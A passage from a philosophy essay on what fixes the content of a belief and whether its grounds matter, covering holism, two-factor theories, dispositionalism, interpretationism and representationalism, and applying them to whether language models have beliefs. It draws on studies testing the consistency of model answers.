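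Ani and Sanjay are a less extreme example than Mrs T. They agree that salmon are fish but disagree about whales. An atomist would say that they have exactly the same belief about salmon, whereas a holist would say that the contents differ slightly. In support, the holist can imagine their views drifting so far apart that they clearly no longer share the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that any sharp cut-off along the way would seem artificial. That makes it tempting to say that their beliefs were growing less similar from the start, and that the disagreement about whales had already made a small difference.

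As in Block's remark about baldness, the lack of a sharp boundary doesn't show that the first small step made any difference. If Ani would stop thinking that whales are fish on learning that they breathe air and suckle their young, she and Sanjay have the same standard for what counts as a fish, and she is misinformed about whales. If she already knows these facts and counts any finned sea animal as a fish, it is more plausible that her belief about salmon differs from his. How many beliefs they share seems to matter less than what each would accept as a reason for calling something a fish.

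### Changing one's mind without changing the subject

Ludwig defines an extreme holism on which the content of each of a person's thoughts depends partly on the content of every other. It follows that two people can share one thought only if they share all their thoughts. Ludwig doubts that anyone has seriously held this view and argues that it is self-contradictory. However, a holist who counts every inference as part of content faces much the same consequences.

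One of them concerns changes of mind. Block imagines accepting the sentence "Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon" and later rejecting it. What someone accepts affects what they infer, so rejecting the sentence changes its inferential role. On this kind of holism, its meaning changes too, so the claim the person now rejects is not the one they used to accept. It is then hard to see how anyone could reason about whether to give up a particular belief.

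Disagreement between people raises the same difficulty. If one person infers that a snake is dangerous from its rattling and another does not, then on this view they mean different things by "snake", and there is no single claim about rattling snakes that one accepts and the other denies. Agreement is just as hard to explain, because any two people are bound to differ in some connected belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that drawing a new conclusion would seem invalid, because a word would mean something different in the conclusion than in the premises.

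Gilbert Harman and Block reply that similarity of meaning, which comes in degrees, can replace sameness of meaning. On this view, someone who changes her mind about Bernini now rejects something similar to what she used to accept. The reply fits ordinary practice, but Block admits that nobody has said in any detail what the dimensions of similarity are. Fodor and Ernest Lepore raise a more basic problem. Two people's ideas of a cat seem similar because both people believe that cats are mammals and make good pets. But a strict holist can't say that they share those beliefs, because they will also mean different things by "mammal" and "pet".

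Two-factor theories address this problem by dividing content into an internal role and a reference. Two people who disagree about Bernini are talking about the same man and the same lead, however differently they reason, and at most one of them is right. The internal role, which philosophers call narrow content, explains how each person thinks and acts. A holist can then also explain similarity in content by treating two people's inferences as the same if they connect claims that are true under the same conditions.

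Fodor objects that the two factors can conflict. The thought expressed by "water is wet" on Twin Earth has the same internal role as the corresponding thought on Earth. If internal role fixes a thought's content, the Twin Earth thought is true only if water is wet. But its causal links make it true if XYZ is wet. Fodor concludes that the theory gives the thought incompatible truth conditions. Senor (1992), in *Two-factor theories, meaning holism, and intentionalistic psychology*, replies that Fodor has misdescribed the theory. In Block's version, the internal factor has no truth conditions of its own and determines content only together with the other factor. This answers the charge of contradiction, but it doesn't explain what keeps the factors matched, or why, as Fodor and Lepore ask, a word could not have the internal role of "water" and refer to the number four.

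On a two-factor theory, the engineer and her neighbour have beliefs with the same reference and truth conditions but different internal roles. Whether they believe the same thing depends on whether we compare what would make their beliefs true or how each would reason from them.

Holists have other ways to reduce the instability. Akeel Bilgrami holds that only the beliefs that matter in a given conversation count toward content. Two people discussing whether to put sugar in coffee need to share the belief that sugar is sweet, but not much else about it. This works less well when they disagree about the point under discussion. Robert Brandom ties content to the inferences that people ought to make, which vary much less than the ones they do make. Quine, Davidson and Putnam question the objection, because they reject any clear distinction between disagreeing with someone and changing the subject.

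Fodor and Lepore also argue that holism would rule out psychological laws about specific beliefs. One candidate is that believing one is in immediate danger causes a release of adrenalin. If no two people have exactly the same belief about danger, there is no single belief for the law to be about. Block replies that psychologists can state laws without mentioning particular contents. For example, if someone has any goal and believes that a certain action is necessary to achieve it, they will try to perform that action. He compares laws about specific beliefs to the claim that large slippery rocks on mountaintops can damage cars on the roads below, which is true but is not a law of physics.

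This reply is reasonable for a theoretical science, but most everyday predictions about people mention specific beliefs. For example, a driver who thinks a bridge will hold ten tonnes is more likely to take a nine-tonne lorry over it than one who thinks it will not. A holist can keep such generalisations only as rough ones that cover people with sufficiently similar beliefs, and so still needs an account of similarity.

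### Most of the role

David Lewis suggested a way for people to share a meaning without accepting all the same inferences. Something can have a role if it fits most of the role's description. Block illustrates this with the word "if". Suppose inferences A, B and C are closely tied to its meaning. We could define "if" as whatever satisfies A and B, or A and C, or B and C. Two people could then disagree about C while meaning the same thing by "if". Block notes that a looser definition also makes it more likely that several relations will satisfy it.

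"Most" can mean two things here, as an example shows. People who are told that an animal is a fish might infer that it (a) has scales, (b) lays eggs, (c) has fins, (d) lives in water, (e) breathes through gills and (f) is cold-blooded. Rosa accepts a, b, c and d, Tom accepts b, c, d and e, and Wen accepts c, d, e and f. All three say that salmon are fish.

Suppose that two people have the same belief about salmon if they share at least three of these inferences. Rosa and Tom share b, c and d, so they have the same belief. Tom and Wen share c, d and e, so they do too. But Rosa and Wen share only c and d, so they have different beliefs. That cannot be right if "same" means identical, because identity is transitive. If Rosa's belief is identical in content to Tom's, and Tom's to Wen's, then Rosa's must be identical to Wen's. Similarity is not transitive, so two beliefs can be similar enough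 to pass this test without being identical in content.

Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. If people have to share all four inferences, no two of these three have the same belief. If they have to share only two, all three have the same belief, but the difficulty returns when we add Yusuf, who accepts {d, e, f, g}, where g is a further inference. He shares d and e with Tom, but only d with Rosa.

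Lewis's proposal avoids this result because it compares each person with a fixed list of inferences rather than with other people. Suppose the list for "fish" is {b, c, d, e}, and anyone who accepts at least three of these has the belief that salmon are fish. Tom accepts all four, Rosa accepts b, c and d, and Wen accepts c, d and e. Transitivity isn't a problem because all three meet the same condition. However, if the list is {a, b, c, d}, Wen accepts only two of the inferences and no longer qualifies. Lewis's holist therefore has the problem molecularists already had, which is choosing the list.

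The example also assumes that Rosa's inference c is the same inference as Wen's, which a strict holist can't do without something like a two-factor theory.

### Which inferences involve justification

The argument from confirmation leads directly to content dependence because it makes what counts as evidence part of meaning, but other forms of holism need not lead there. For many inferential-role theorists, an inference is any step that a thinker is disposed to take from one belief to another. The step may be a bad one, and the thinker may not even regard the first belief as supporting the second. Suppose that every Friday the 13th the neighbour becomes convinced that the bridge is unsafe, although he would never offer the date as a reason. If this habit helps fix the content of his belief, that content depends on how his mind works, but not on justification.

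Holism about inference therefore supports content dependence only if, in the inferences that constitute content, some claims justify others or the believer at least treats them as doing so. Fodor's definition of holism, which Senor quotes, uses the weaker condition. It says that a belief's content depends on all its "epistemic liaisons", the claims whose truth or falsity the believer takes to be relevant to whether the belief is true. In Senor's example, a newspaper's sports page is relevant to whether a basketball team won last night, but the colour of grass is not. A claim can be an epistemic liaison even if it is a terrible reason for the belief. Someone who trusts tea leaves, for example, takes the pattern in the cup to be relevant to whether a defendant is guilty.

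Even with that condition, extreme holism gives grounds little special importance. It implies that the engineer and her neighbour believe different things about the bridge, but it implies the same, for the same reasons, about two engineers who did the same calculation and disagree about whales. Giving justification a special role requires a molecularist view, on which only a few inferences fix content, and those inferences must be justifying ones. For example, perhaps nobody can believe that a bridge will hold ten tonnes without treating its collapse under nine as evidence that it would not have held ten. The engineer and her neighbour both meet this condition, so on such a view they can share a content even if their actual grounds differ.

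### A language model's place among sentences

The case for meaning in a system trained only on text is stronger under holism than under a theory that requires causal contact with the world. Some theorists explain a word's meaning by its distribution, the pattern of other words that occur around it in a large body of text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the theories that lead to holism, and notes that people mostly associate it with language models but increasingly suggest it for human language too. Rapaport, in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, argues that an expression's meaning is its role in a complete system of expressions. He thinks relations among symbols can provide all the semantics needed for a computational theory of language understanding. On that view, a language model's lack of eyes and hands would not prevent its words from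 having meaning.

Sentences with similar distributions can still have different inferential roles. "The bridge will hold" and "the bridge will collapse" can occur in similar surroundings, but they support opposite conclusions. Showing that a model's state has the right inferential role would require showing that its answers to related questions fit together. A model that answers that the bridge will hold ten tonnes should also answer that a nine-tonne lorry can cross, and should withdraw both answers when told that the supports have cracked. If its answers fit together in this way across many questions, a molecularist has good reason to say that its state has the same content as the engineer's belief. An extreme holist would deny that the content is the same, but would also deny that the engineer shares the belief with her colleagues.

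An isolated claim is a harder case. Stich imagines a man called Paul who acquires a single sentence from a future scientific theory without the rest of the theory. Paul sometimes says the sentence aloud, but Stich thinks that from a commonsense point of view he hardly has a belief at all. A language model might be in a similar position if researchers edit one claim into its weights and the change doesn't spread to related claims. But Paul and Mrs T lack the other beliefs that their sentences would need to interact with, and the sentences would work normally if those beliefs were in place. The edited model may still have plenty of information about the subject, but the new claim doesn't interact with it. A theorist who classifies beliefs by their potential causes and effects therefore has to say that Mrs T still believes that McKinley was assassinated, but can agree with the holist that the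 edited model does not have the ordinary belief.

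## Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Theories can classify a belief by its causes, its effects, or both. The engineer's calculation and the uncle's remark helped cause the two beliefs. A theory that counts only effects can consider the calculation and the remark only if they affect what the two people are later ready to say, do or reconsider.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four relations that functionalists often treat as characteristic of belief. Two concern the causes of belief. Thinking about premises from which a conclusion follows typically causes belief in the conclusion, and looking at a red shirt in good light typically causes the belief that it is red. The other two concern the effects of belief. People who believe something typically assert it when speaking sincerely, and people who believe that an action would get them what they want typically come to intend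 it. Dispositionalists treat only the relations to effects as characteristic of belief, but they can still accept the relations to causes as rough generalisations.

### What the engineer and her neighbour are ready to do

Traditional dispositional accounts, which define belief by how someone is disposed to act, face an objection that goes back at least to Roderick Chisholm in 1957. How people act on a belief depends on what else they believe and want. Someone who expects rain takes an umbrella only if he wants to stay dry and thinks the umbrella will keep him dry. It therefore seems impossible to define a belief by behaviour without mentioning other mental states. Critics also point out that some beliefs hardly show in behaviour. For example, a Muscovite who thought in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason to hide it.

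Liberal dispositionalists respond by no longer defining belief by outward behaviour alone. In Schwitzgebel's version, set out in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000), each belief has a dispositional stereotype, the cluster of dispositions that people tend to associate with it. These include dispositions to behave in certain ways, to have conscious experiences, such as surprise, and to enter other mental states, for instance by drawing a conclusion. To believe something is to match its stereotype closely enough, in the respects that matter in the context. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, and each holds only if nothing interferes. If the neighbour keeps quiet about the bridge because he has a bet on it, his silence doesn't count against his believing that it will hold.

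The engineer and her neighbour both match the stereotype for believing that the bridge will hold ten tonnes. Each would say so if asked, would send a nine-tonne lorry across, and would be shocked if the bridge collapsed. But if someone asks why, she will produce her figures and he will mention his uncle. If the steel turns out to be thinner than the drawings show, she will redo her calculation, while he may ignore the news. If they learn that the uncle was talking about a different bridge, the neighbour will lose confidence and she won't.

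So their grounds do affect their dispositions, but these effects probably aren't part of the belief that the bridge will hold. The stereotype for that belief plausibly includes a readiness to reconsider if cracks open in the deck. It doesn't include anything about the steel or the neighbour's uncle, since many people could believe the bridge will hold without having heard of either. The engineer's reaction is more naturally explained by her belief about how strength depends on thickness, and the neighbour's by his belief that his uncle knows the bridge. On this view, they share the belief about the bridge but differ in related beliefs. Schwitzgebel's appeal to context leaves some room for a different conclusion, since the ability to defend the load limit might be the disposition that matters most to a council that needs a witness.

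The traces can also be misleading. Suppose the neighbour memorises the engineer's figures and recites them when asked. He now defends his belief as she does, although he would still give it up only if his uncle took back the remark. What would change someone's mind is better evidence of their grounds than what they would say in defence, but even that evidence fails when people forget their grounds. A woman who has forgotten reading about the bridge in a newspaper may have no disposition today that points back to the article. If only forward-looking dispositions count, the article has no bearing on what she believes now.

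Dispositionalism therefore gives little support to basis dependence, the claim that a token belief would have been a different one if it had been held on different grounds. If the engineer had relied on her own uncle, she would still have matched the stereotype. Schwitzgebel compares belief to personality traits, and two people can be equally hot-tempered even if one inherited her temper and the other acquired his at sea.

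### Why functionalists also look back

Schwitzgebel thinks an account of belief needs only effects, though he has no serious objection to one that includes causes as well. He traces functionalists' inclusion of causes to their larger project. Philosophers such as David Armstrong and Sydney Shoemaker wanted to define mental states without using any mental terms. Chisholm's objection shows that dispositions to behave aren't enough for that, so they added the typical physical causes of mental states and the relations among those states. They hoped to characterise the whole network by its sensory input and behavioural output. Someone who is happy to mention experiences and desires in an account of belief doesn't have this reason to include causes.

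Content externalism seems to pose a problem for dispositionalism. In Putnam's story, a man on Earth has beliefs about water, while his internal duplicate on Twin Earth has beliefs about another liquid. If their dispositions are the same, a dispositionalist seems unable to explain the difference. Schwitzgebel replies that some dispositions involve the past or the surroundings. For example, only the man from Earth is disposed to treat a glass of water as the same stuff he drank as a child. Schwitzgebel also doubts that the twins' beliefs differ for every purpose. He imagines that both are water treatment engineers who are miraculously teleported to each other's planet. Their new colleagues can continue the project with them because the two men have the same opinions about treating water.

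Under this reply, a person's history matters again because it affects how his dispositions are described. But the history that matters is what he drank, and that still leaves out his reasons for believing anything about it.

Functionalists also consider a belief's typical causes, but this wouldn't distinguish the engineer's belief from her neighbour's either, because reasoning and testimony are both typical causes of belief.

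### The interpreter's search for a rational pattern

Justification has a larger role in Donald Davidson's interpretationism. Davidson asks how someone could work out what a stranger believes without knowing any of the stranger's language. Suppose the stranger stands by the bridge. Whenever a loaded lorry approaches, he says a certain sentence and waves the driver on. One morning a crack appears in a support, and he stops saying it and turns the lorries back. An interpreter would guess that the sentence means "The bridge will hold."

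That guess depends on assumptions about what is reasonable. The interpreter assumes that the stranger can see the crack, that he takes it as a reason to doubt the bridge, and that he doesn't want drivers to drown. Without these assumptions, the interpreter could just as well take the sentence to mean that the bridge is about to collapse, and the speaker to be a man who enjoys accidents but has grown bored of them. Davidson generalises this into a principle of charity, which says that an interpreter has to treat a speaker as largely consistent and largely right about the surroundings. He called the method of interpretation "nothing but epistemology seen in the mirror of meaning", a line Malpas uses as an epigraph in *Davidson's Holism*. Epistemology is about what supports what, and an interpreter uses the same norms to find out what a speaker's sentences mean.

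Charity could be good advice for interpreters without being a condition on having beliefs. Detectives have to assume that suspects leave traces, but leaving traces isn't part of what makes someone a thief. According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Davidson gets from the claim about interpreters to the claim about belief by taking up the interpreter's standpoint whenever he asks about the nature of belief, and inferring the role of rational norms from the constraints on interpretation. The inference works if an ideally placed interpreter could find out everything there is to a person's beliefs. Someone who thinks that beliefs are stored representations will reject that premise, and can then treat charity as a useful method that sometimes gives the wrong answer.

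Even if Davidson is right, only a person's beliefs as a whole must be largely rational, which leaves room for individual beliefs with bad grounds. An interpreter can make sense of a juror who trusts tea leaves because so much else that she thinks and does is reasonable. The neighbour's trust in his uncle is even easier to understand, so Davidson's interpreter would attribute the same belief about the bridge to the neighbour and the engineer. Charity does rule out a speaker for whom nothing counts as a reason for anything. Davidson's requirement therefore gives some support to general forms of content dependence and attitude dependence, but none to the idea that different grounds make different beliefs.

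Daniel Dennett's test is less demanding. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. An observer taking the physical stance uses the laws of nature, for example to predict a diver's path to the water. One taking the design stance assumes that a thing will work as it should, and so predicts that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill. One taking the intentional stance attributes beliefs and desires to a system and predicts that it will act rationally on them. When Heddy boards up her windows, stocks up on food and makes certain phone calls, an observer can see what these actions have in common by attributing to her the belief that a hurricane may be coming. For Dennett, having beliefs means behaving in patterns that the intentional stance captures fairly simply and accurately, and that the other stances would miss.

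This method still assumes rationality, but it does so because the assumption yields good predictions. Dennett accepts that a sufficiently complex chess program has beliefs, for instance that its opponent won't give up a rook for a pawn. Davidson could not accept this, because he holds that only creatures in communication with others can think. On Dennett's test, a belief's grounds matter when mentioning them improves the predictions. They add little to predicting whether the neighbour will let a lorry cross this afternoon, but a good deal to predicting whether he will still let lorries cross after an inspector's report and a quarrel with his uncle.

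Both philosophers also allow that two interpretations of someone may fit equally well, in which case there may be no fact about which is correct. An interpretationist can therefore say that it is sometimes indeterminate whether two people share a belief.

### Whether belief is what produces the pattern

Many philosophers think these accounts confuse belief with its effects. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) hold that believing something means standing in a certain relation to a structured representation in the mind. On their view, psychologists discover what that relation is by finding laws about how people acquire, store and change beliefs. This position, called psychofunctionalism, characterizes belief by its causes as well as its effects.

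One argument against treating beliefs as dispositions is that a disposition needs a trigger to cause anything. A glass doesn't break just because it is fragile; something has to hit it. Similarly, the argument goes, a disposition to wave lorries across a bridge causes nothing until a mental event triggers it, such as the activation of a representation. A dispositionalist could reply that the real cause is whatever underlies the disposition. But psychologists have found no kind of brain area that corresponds to a given belief, and if the underlying state is a representation, the view is no longer clearly different from representationalism.

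Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite a classic experiment on card sorting. People asked to make a pile of spades and clubs work faster and make fewer mistakes than people asked to make a pile of cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, even though the two piles contain the same cards. They attribute the difference to the form of the sorters' beliefs about the task. The second group's belief contains negations, so a sorter in that group who sees a spade has to translate "spade" before applying the belief. A dispositionalist can say that the two groups have different dispositions, but this just restates the result.

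Further evidence comes from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. In a 1959 study, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people turn knobs for a long time and then asked them to tell others waiting outside that the task was fun. People paid $1 for the lie later said they had liked the task more than people paid $20 did. On the usual explanation, $20 was a good enough reason to lie, but people who had lied for $1 could keep thinking well of themselves only by coming to believe what they had said. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take this to show that beliefs are inner states with their own laws of change, many of which would surprise anyone relying on common sense.

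Their laws take into account how a belief was caused, but they give no special place to justification. The low-paid liars changed their minds to feel better about themselves. In the sleeper effect, another of these laws, someone reads a claim in an unreliable newspaper and rejects it because of the source, but over time stops connecting the claim with the source and believes it more strongly. If beliefs behave like this, a theory can take a belief's causes into account and still treat it as the same belief whether it has good grounds, bad grounds or none that the believer remembers.

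In reply, Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, argues that representationalism commits its defenders to too much detail about how the mind works. Suppose a haulier who knows the bridge sends a lorry across. If a stored representation caused her decision, we should in principle be able to say which one. It might be that the bridge will hold ten tonnes, that it will hold this lorry, that it is stronger than it looks, or all of these together. Schwitzgebel thinks it is a mistake to expect an exact answer. It is also unclear which of these claims she had already stored and which she could have worked out on the spot. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum regard the question of what is stored as empirical because, other things being equal, people should judge a stored claim faster than one they have to infer.

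The two sides also disagree about cases in which people would naturally say that someone sort of believes something. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, a man gets an email saying that a bridge is closed, sets off towards it anyway, and remembers the email only when he sees the bridge. A dispositionalist can describe what he was and wasn't ready to do on the way, and add that there is no further fact about whether he believed the bridge was closed. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that he had stored the belief but failed to retrieve it. They admit that their theory will often conflict with what people ordinarily say about who believes what.

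Their explanation of the man's mistake is more informative, and the card experiment is hard to explain without some kind of internal structure. But Schwitzgebel doesn't deny that such structure exists. He claims that it produces the pattern that constitutes belief, much as a person's nervous system produces her extraversion but isn't the extraversion itself. The experiments are evidence about human beings, and they leave open whether something that behaved like a believer but wasn't subject to dissonance would have beliefs.

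### Superficialism and belief*

In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel defines superficialism, his own position, as the view that whether someone believes something depends entirely on comparatively observable facts, not on deeper facts about neurons or cognitive mechanisms. His version counts conscious experience among the superficial facts. On his view, causal history matters only if having the relevant dispositions requires it.

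Schwitzgebel's main argument is about why people want to know what others believe. He imagines a word, "schmelief", for states that produce all the actions, feelings and inferences of belief through a different inner mechanism. Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan schmelieves it. Anyone buying a birthday present for either of them would want one word for what they share, and Schwitzgebel thinks "belief" already is that word. The argument is persuasive for cases like this one. But people who ask what someone believes sometimes also want to know whether to trust it, and a common word for Trina's and Jordan's states leaves out the information they need to decide.

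Schwitzgebel treats experience as part of belief, so on his account whether a language model believes anything depends partly on whether it is conscious. Because he expects no agreement on that for a long time, he introduces "belief\*" for the same pattern of dispositions without any claim about consciousness. Roughly, a model has the belief\* that the old bridge will hold if it meets five conditions. It consistently says so when asked. It often says things consistent with the claim when the claim bears on another topic. It rarely denies the claim or says it doesn't know. It usually draws the obvious conclusions when they matter to what it is writing. It keeps doing all this unless someone presents new evidence against the claim.

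Schwitzgebel tested models against these conditions in March 2025 and found that the models generally failed. ChatGPT 4.5 was inconsistent about whether it preferred waffles or eggs. When asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered iron, then reasoned its way to the correct answer, cobalt, in the same reply. The models did well enough on common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, for him to think that they plausibly had beliefs\*.

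His last condition gives evidence a modest role, since a model that drops a claim whenever a user sounds doubtful doesn't meet it. None of the conditions concerns where the model got the claim. Two models can have the same belief\* even if one learned about the bridge from inspection reports and the other from a single mistaken forum post, as long as their answers are equally steady.

### One number behind sixteen answers

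Language models have improved a great deal since March 2025. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) measured how consistent the models' answers were. Their approach is close to Dennett's. They asked whether an observer can predict what a model will do next by attributing a degree of belief to it, and they left open whether being predictable in this way is what belief is.

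They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, a model read a patient's profile, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players try to find out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown was whether a particular player was one. The third used materials from social science experiments, and the unknown was whether the average result would be higher in condition A than in condition B.

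Smolin and Wilder collected 16 outputs for every case: one numerical probability, two multiple-choice judgments of how likely the event was, and thirteen yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of these decisions presented the same problems in different ways. For example, one prompt told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. Another offered a bet that would gain four points if the patient had the disease and lose one point otherwise. A third said that missing a case was four times as bad as screening someone healthy. Under all three prompts, anyone who wants only the best average result should screen the patient or take the bet when the probability of disease is above 20%.

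Smolin and Wilder then assumed that behind a model's 16 outputs on a case there is a single number *z*, between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief that the answer is yes. For yes-or-no decisions, they used this equation:

logit Pr(*a*ⱼ = 1 | *z*) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(*z*)

The logit of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The log-odds that the model answers yes to question *j* rise linearly with the log-odds of its degree of belief, *z*. αⱼ reflects how inclined the model is to say yes to that question in general, and βⱼ, which must be positive, reflects how sharply its decision depends on *z*. The model's decision threshold is the value of *z* at which it is equally likely to say yes or no, which occurs when logit(*z*) = −αⱼ/βⱼ.

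βⱼ affects how much a difference in belief changes what a model does. Suppose two models both have a threshold of 20%, but one has *z* = 0.3 and the other has *z* = 0.1. If βⱼ is 4, the first says yes about 90% of the time and the second about 4% of the time. If βⱼ is 1, the figures are about 63% and 31%.

The equation's simplicity matters because a flexible enough formula could reduce almost any behaviour to one number. Smolin and Wilder also assumed that the model's numerical probability varies around *z*, which ties *z* to the ordinary probability scale. They further assumed that the 16 outputs are independent of one another once *z* is fixed, so *z* has to account for everything the outputs have in common. Allowing two hidden numbers, or more flexible curves, did not noticeably improve the predictions.

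To test the predictions, they estimated the αs and βs on some of the cases and set a fifth aside. In the cases set aside, they inferred *z* from the model's three judgments of probability and used it to predict all thirteen decisions. They also did the reverse, predicting the judgments from the decisions. For highly capable models, the concordance index, which is the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions rank correctly, was between 0.8 and 0.95. Guessing would give 0.5. The predictions also explained between 60% and 90% of the variance in the outputs. Weaker models scored much lower, and results broadly followed a general ranking of the models' capabilities. The strongest models acted almost as if they had a fixed cut-off in *z*, whereas a higher *z* made weaker models only somewhat more likely to say yes.

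A harder test was whether the equation would work for kinds of question it had not been fitted to. For this, Smolin and Wilder used a version with the same α and β for every framing:

logit Pr(*a*ⱼ = 1 | *z*) = α + β · [logit(*z*) − logit(τⱼ)]

Here τⱼ is the threshold that the prompt implies, such as 20%, so the predicted decision depends on how far the model's degree of belief is above or below it. They fitted this version to two of the three framings and predicted the third, did the same with the three domains, and then predicted a new framing and a new domain together. An observer still needed some of the model's other answers about a new case to infer *z*. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked decisions almost perfectly and explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance. They were much less accurate for weaker models.

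Weaker models were also more sensitive to wording. They often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in other terms, while the strongest models largely didn't. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the weaker models may have something like degrees of belief, since their answers rose and fell together, but that they don't consistently convert these degrees into probabilities. In the best models, just asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance available from all the other answers.

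This is good evidence that strong models behave coherently enough for it to be useful to describe them as having beliefs, at least for single decisions about a yes-or-no unknown. It is less directly relevant to the model that affirms the sentence about the bridge, because that example concerns a claim stored in the weights during training. Each prompt in the experiments supplied the relevant information and asked the model to reason before answering, so the results concern opinions formed on the spot, which could vary from one run of reasoning to the next. Smolin and Wilder also grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

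The results also cannot show why a model has a particular degree of belief. Suppose two models read about the same 70-year-old patient and both have *z* = 0.3, one because of his age and the other because of his salt intake. If they also have the same αs and βs, the equation makes the same predictions for both on all thirteen decisions. The better the equation fits, the less those decisions can reveal about each model's grounds, because *z* already accounts for what the decisions have in common. To tell the models apart, a researcher would have to change the evidence, for instance by correcting the patient's age to 40. Only the model that relied on age should then lower its estimate.

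## Whether a state must respond to evidence to be a belief

Correcting a patient's age can show whether a model relied on it, but only if the model can change its estimate. Attitude dependence is the claim that a state is a belief only if it responds to evidence or reasons. On this view, an estimate that no correction would change is not a belief, and neither is the neighbour's state if even open cracks would not change his answer. But philosophers have connected belief with evidence in several ways, and some of these views allow that the stubborn neighbour has a belief.

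### Being subject to a standard and being able to meet it

Nishi Shah and David Velleman argued in 2005 that a belief is correct only if it is true, and that applying this standard to a state is part of thinking of it as a belief. This helps explain why someone who wonders whether to believe that a bridge will hold asks whether it will hold. An offer of money for believing it doesn't help answer that question. By contrast, someone who only supposes that the bridge will hold has made no mistake if it collapses.

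Nick Zangwill makes the related claim that beliefs are by their nature subject to norms of inference. If the neighbour believes that the bridge will hold anything up to ten tonnes and that a certain lorry weighs nine, he ought not to conclude that the lorry will bring the bridge down. He might conclude it anyway and still have both beliefs, because a norm can apply to someone who breaks it.

Both claims concern how to assess a belief, and neither alone establishes what a believer must be able to do. A speed limit applies to a car even if its brakes have failed. Similarly, a state might be incorrect or irrational even though no evidence could change it. *Defending Evidence‐Resistant Beliefs* (Viedge, 2018) describes a common argument that beliefs must respond to evidence because truth governs them, but this argument needs a further premise.

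Helton (2020), in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, argues that believers must be *able* to revise their beliefs in response to evidence. Someone can have that ability and seldom use it, so her claim is weaker than the view, held by many philosophers, that people are strongly inclined to revise their beliefs when the evidence goes against them. Helton doubts that view because psychologists have found that people often hold on to a view despite counter-evidence, and some findings suggest that people believe by default whatever they consider.

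### From "ought" to "can"

Helton's argument has two premises, which she takes to hold necessarily, for every possible believer:

1. If someone believes that p and has strong enough evidence that p is false, with nothing to defeat that evidence, she has a rational obligation to revise her belief.
2. If someone has a rational obligation to revise a mental state, she can revise it with the psychological mechanisms and skills she already has.

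If a state must respond to evidence to be a belief, then anyone who believes that p and has evidence against p can revise the belief. On this view, if a person can't, her state must be something else, such as a supposition or a pretence. Revising a belief can mean becoming less confident, suspending judgment or giving the belief up. If no possible evidence could count against a view, such as the view that nothing is both round and square, a belief in it meets this requirement trivially.

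The obligation to revise can conflict with other obligations. In one of Helton's examples, a parent believes that her child did not shoplift and then watches surveillance footage of the theft. Morality might require her to trust the child, but this moral obligation would outweigh the rational one without removing it. A familiar objection is that people can't be obligated to believe anything because they can't choose their beliefs. Helton replies that it isn't obvious that people can choose their emotions either, yet someone who has needlessly hurt a friend ought to feel remorse. The friend could reasonably resent learning that the remorse was faked. Helton suggests that people can be blamed for whatever reflects what they care about, and a belief can reflect how much someone cares about the truth.

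Helton supports the step from "ought" to "can" by comparing two people with the same false belief about what a text says. Both look at a Mandarin translation that would correct them, but only one reads Mandarin, and only she can have an obligation to change her mind. A critic could say that the other person lacks the evidence, so Helton adds a second case. Someone partway through a long proof has all the evidence she needs for a difficult conclusion but has reached the limit of her mental capacity. She seems to have no obligation to draw the conclusion, and a lack of evidence can't be the reason.

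Sharon Ryan's counter-example concerns a man so fond of a friend that he can't accept overwhelming evidence that the friend stole from him. Surely he ought to accept it, and Helton agrees, but says that he can in the sense that matters. His affection is a mental state, not a mechanism or skill, and he would change his mind if it faded. By the same test, the neighbour's loyalty to his uncle doesn't stop him from having a belief about the bridge, provided that he would take the cracks seriously if they fell out.

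In Helton's hardest case, which she invents, Sheryl believes on good evidence that the local farmers' market is on Fridays. A small brain lesion then leaves her unable to revise this view but otherwise leaves her mind intact. Friends tell her that the market has moved to Sundays, she sees flyers announcing the move, and she even comes across the market on a Sunday. She still turns up every Friday with her bags and shopping list. Helton concludes that Sheryl no longer believes that the market is on Fridays.

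One could conclude instead that Sheryl still believes it but that the lesion has released her from the obligation to revise it, which would make her an exception to the first premise. In *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, Flores rejects that premise on different grounds, arguing that animals have beliefs but that it makes no sense to say a bee ought to revise one.

Helton replies that Sheryl seems to have a belief only because she sincerely asserts that the market is on Fridays, acts on it and reasons from it, and that even all three together may not be enough for belief. She points to Carolyn, the teenage heroine of the novel *Uncle Vampire*, who does all three with the idea that her uncle is a vampire. The idea is a fantasy that helps Carolyn cope with his abuse. She believes the truth about him, and that belief sustains the fantasy. This is a good reason to deny that Carolyn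 believes her uncle is a vampire, but it doesn't apply to Sheryl, who has no hidden knowledge that the market has moved. On Schwitzgebel's dispositional account, Sheryl fits the stereotype for the belief in all but one respect. Helton accepts that her verdict on Sheryl is initially counter-intuitive but thinks the argument justifies it.

### What people use the concept of belief for

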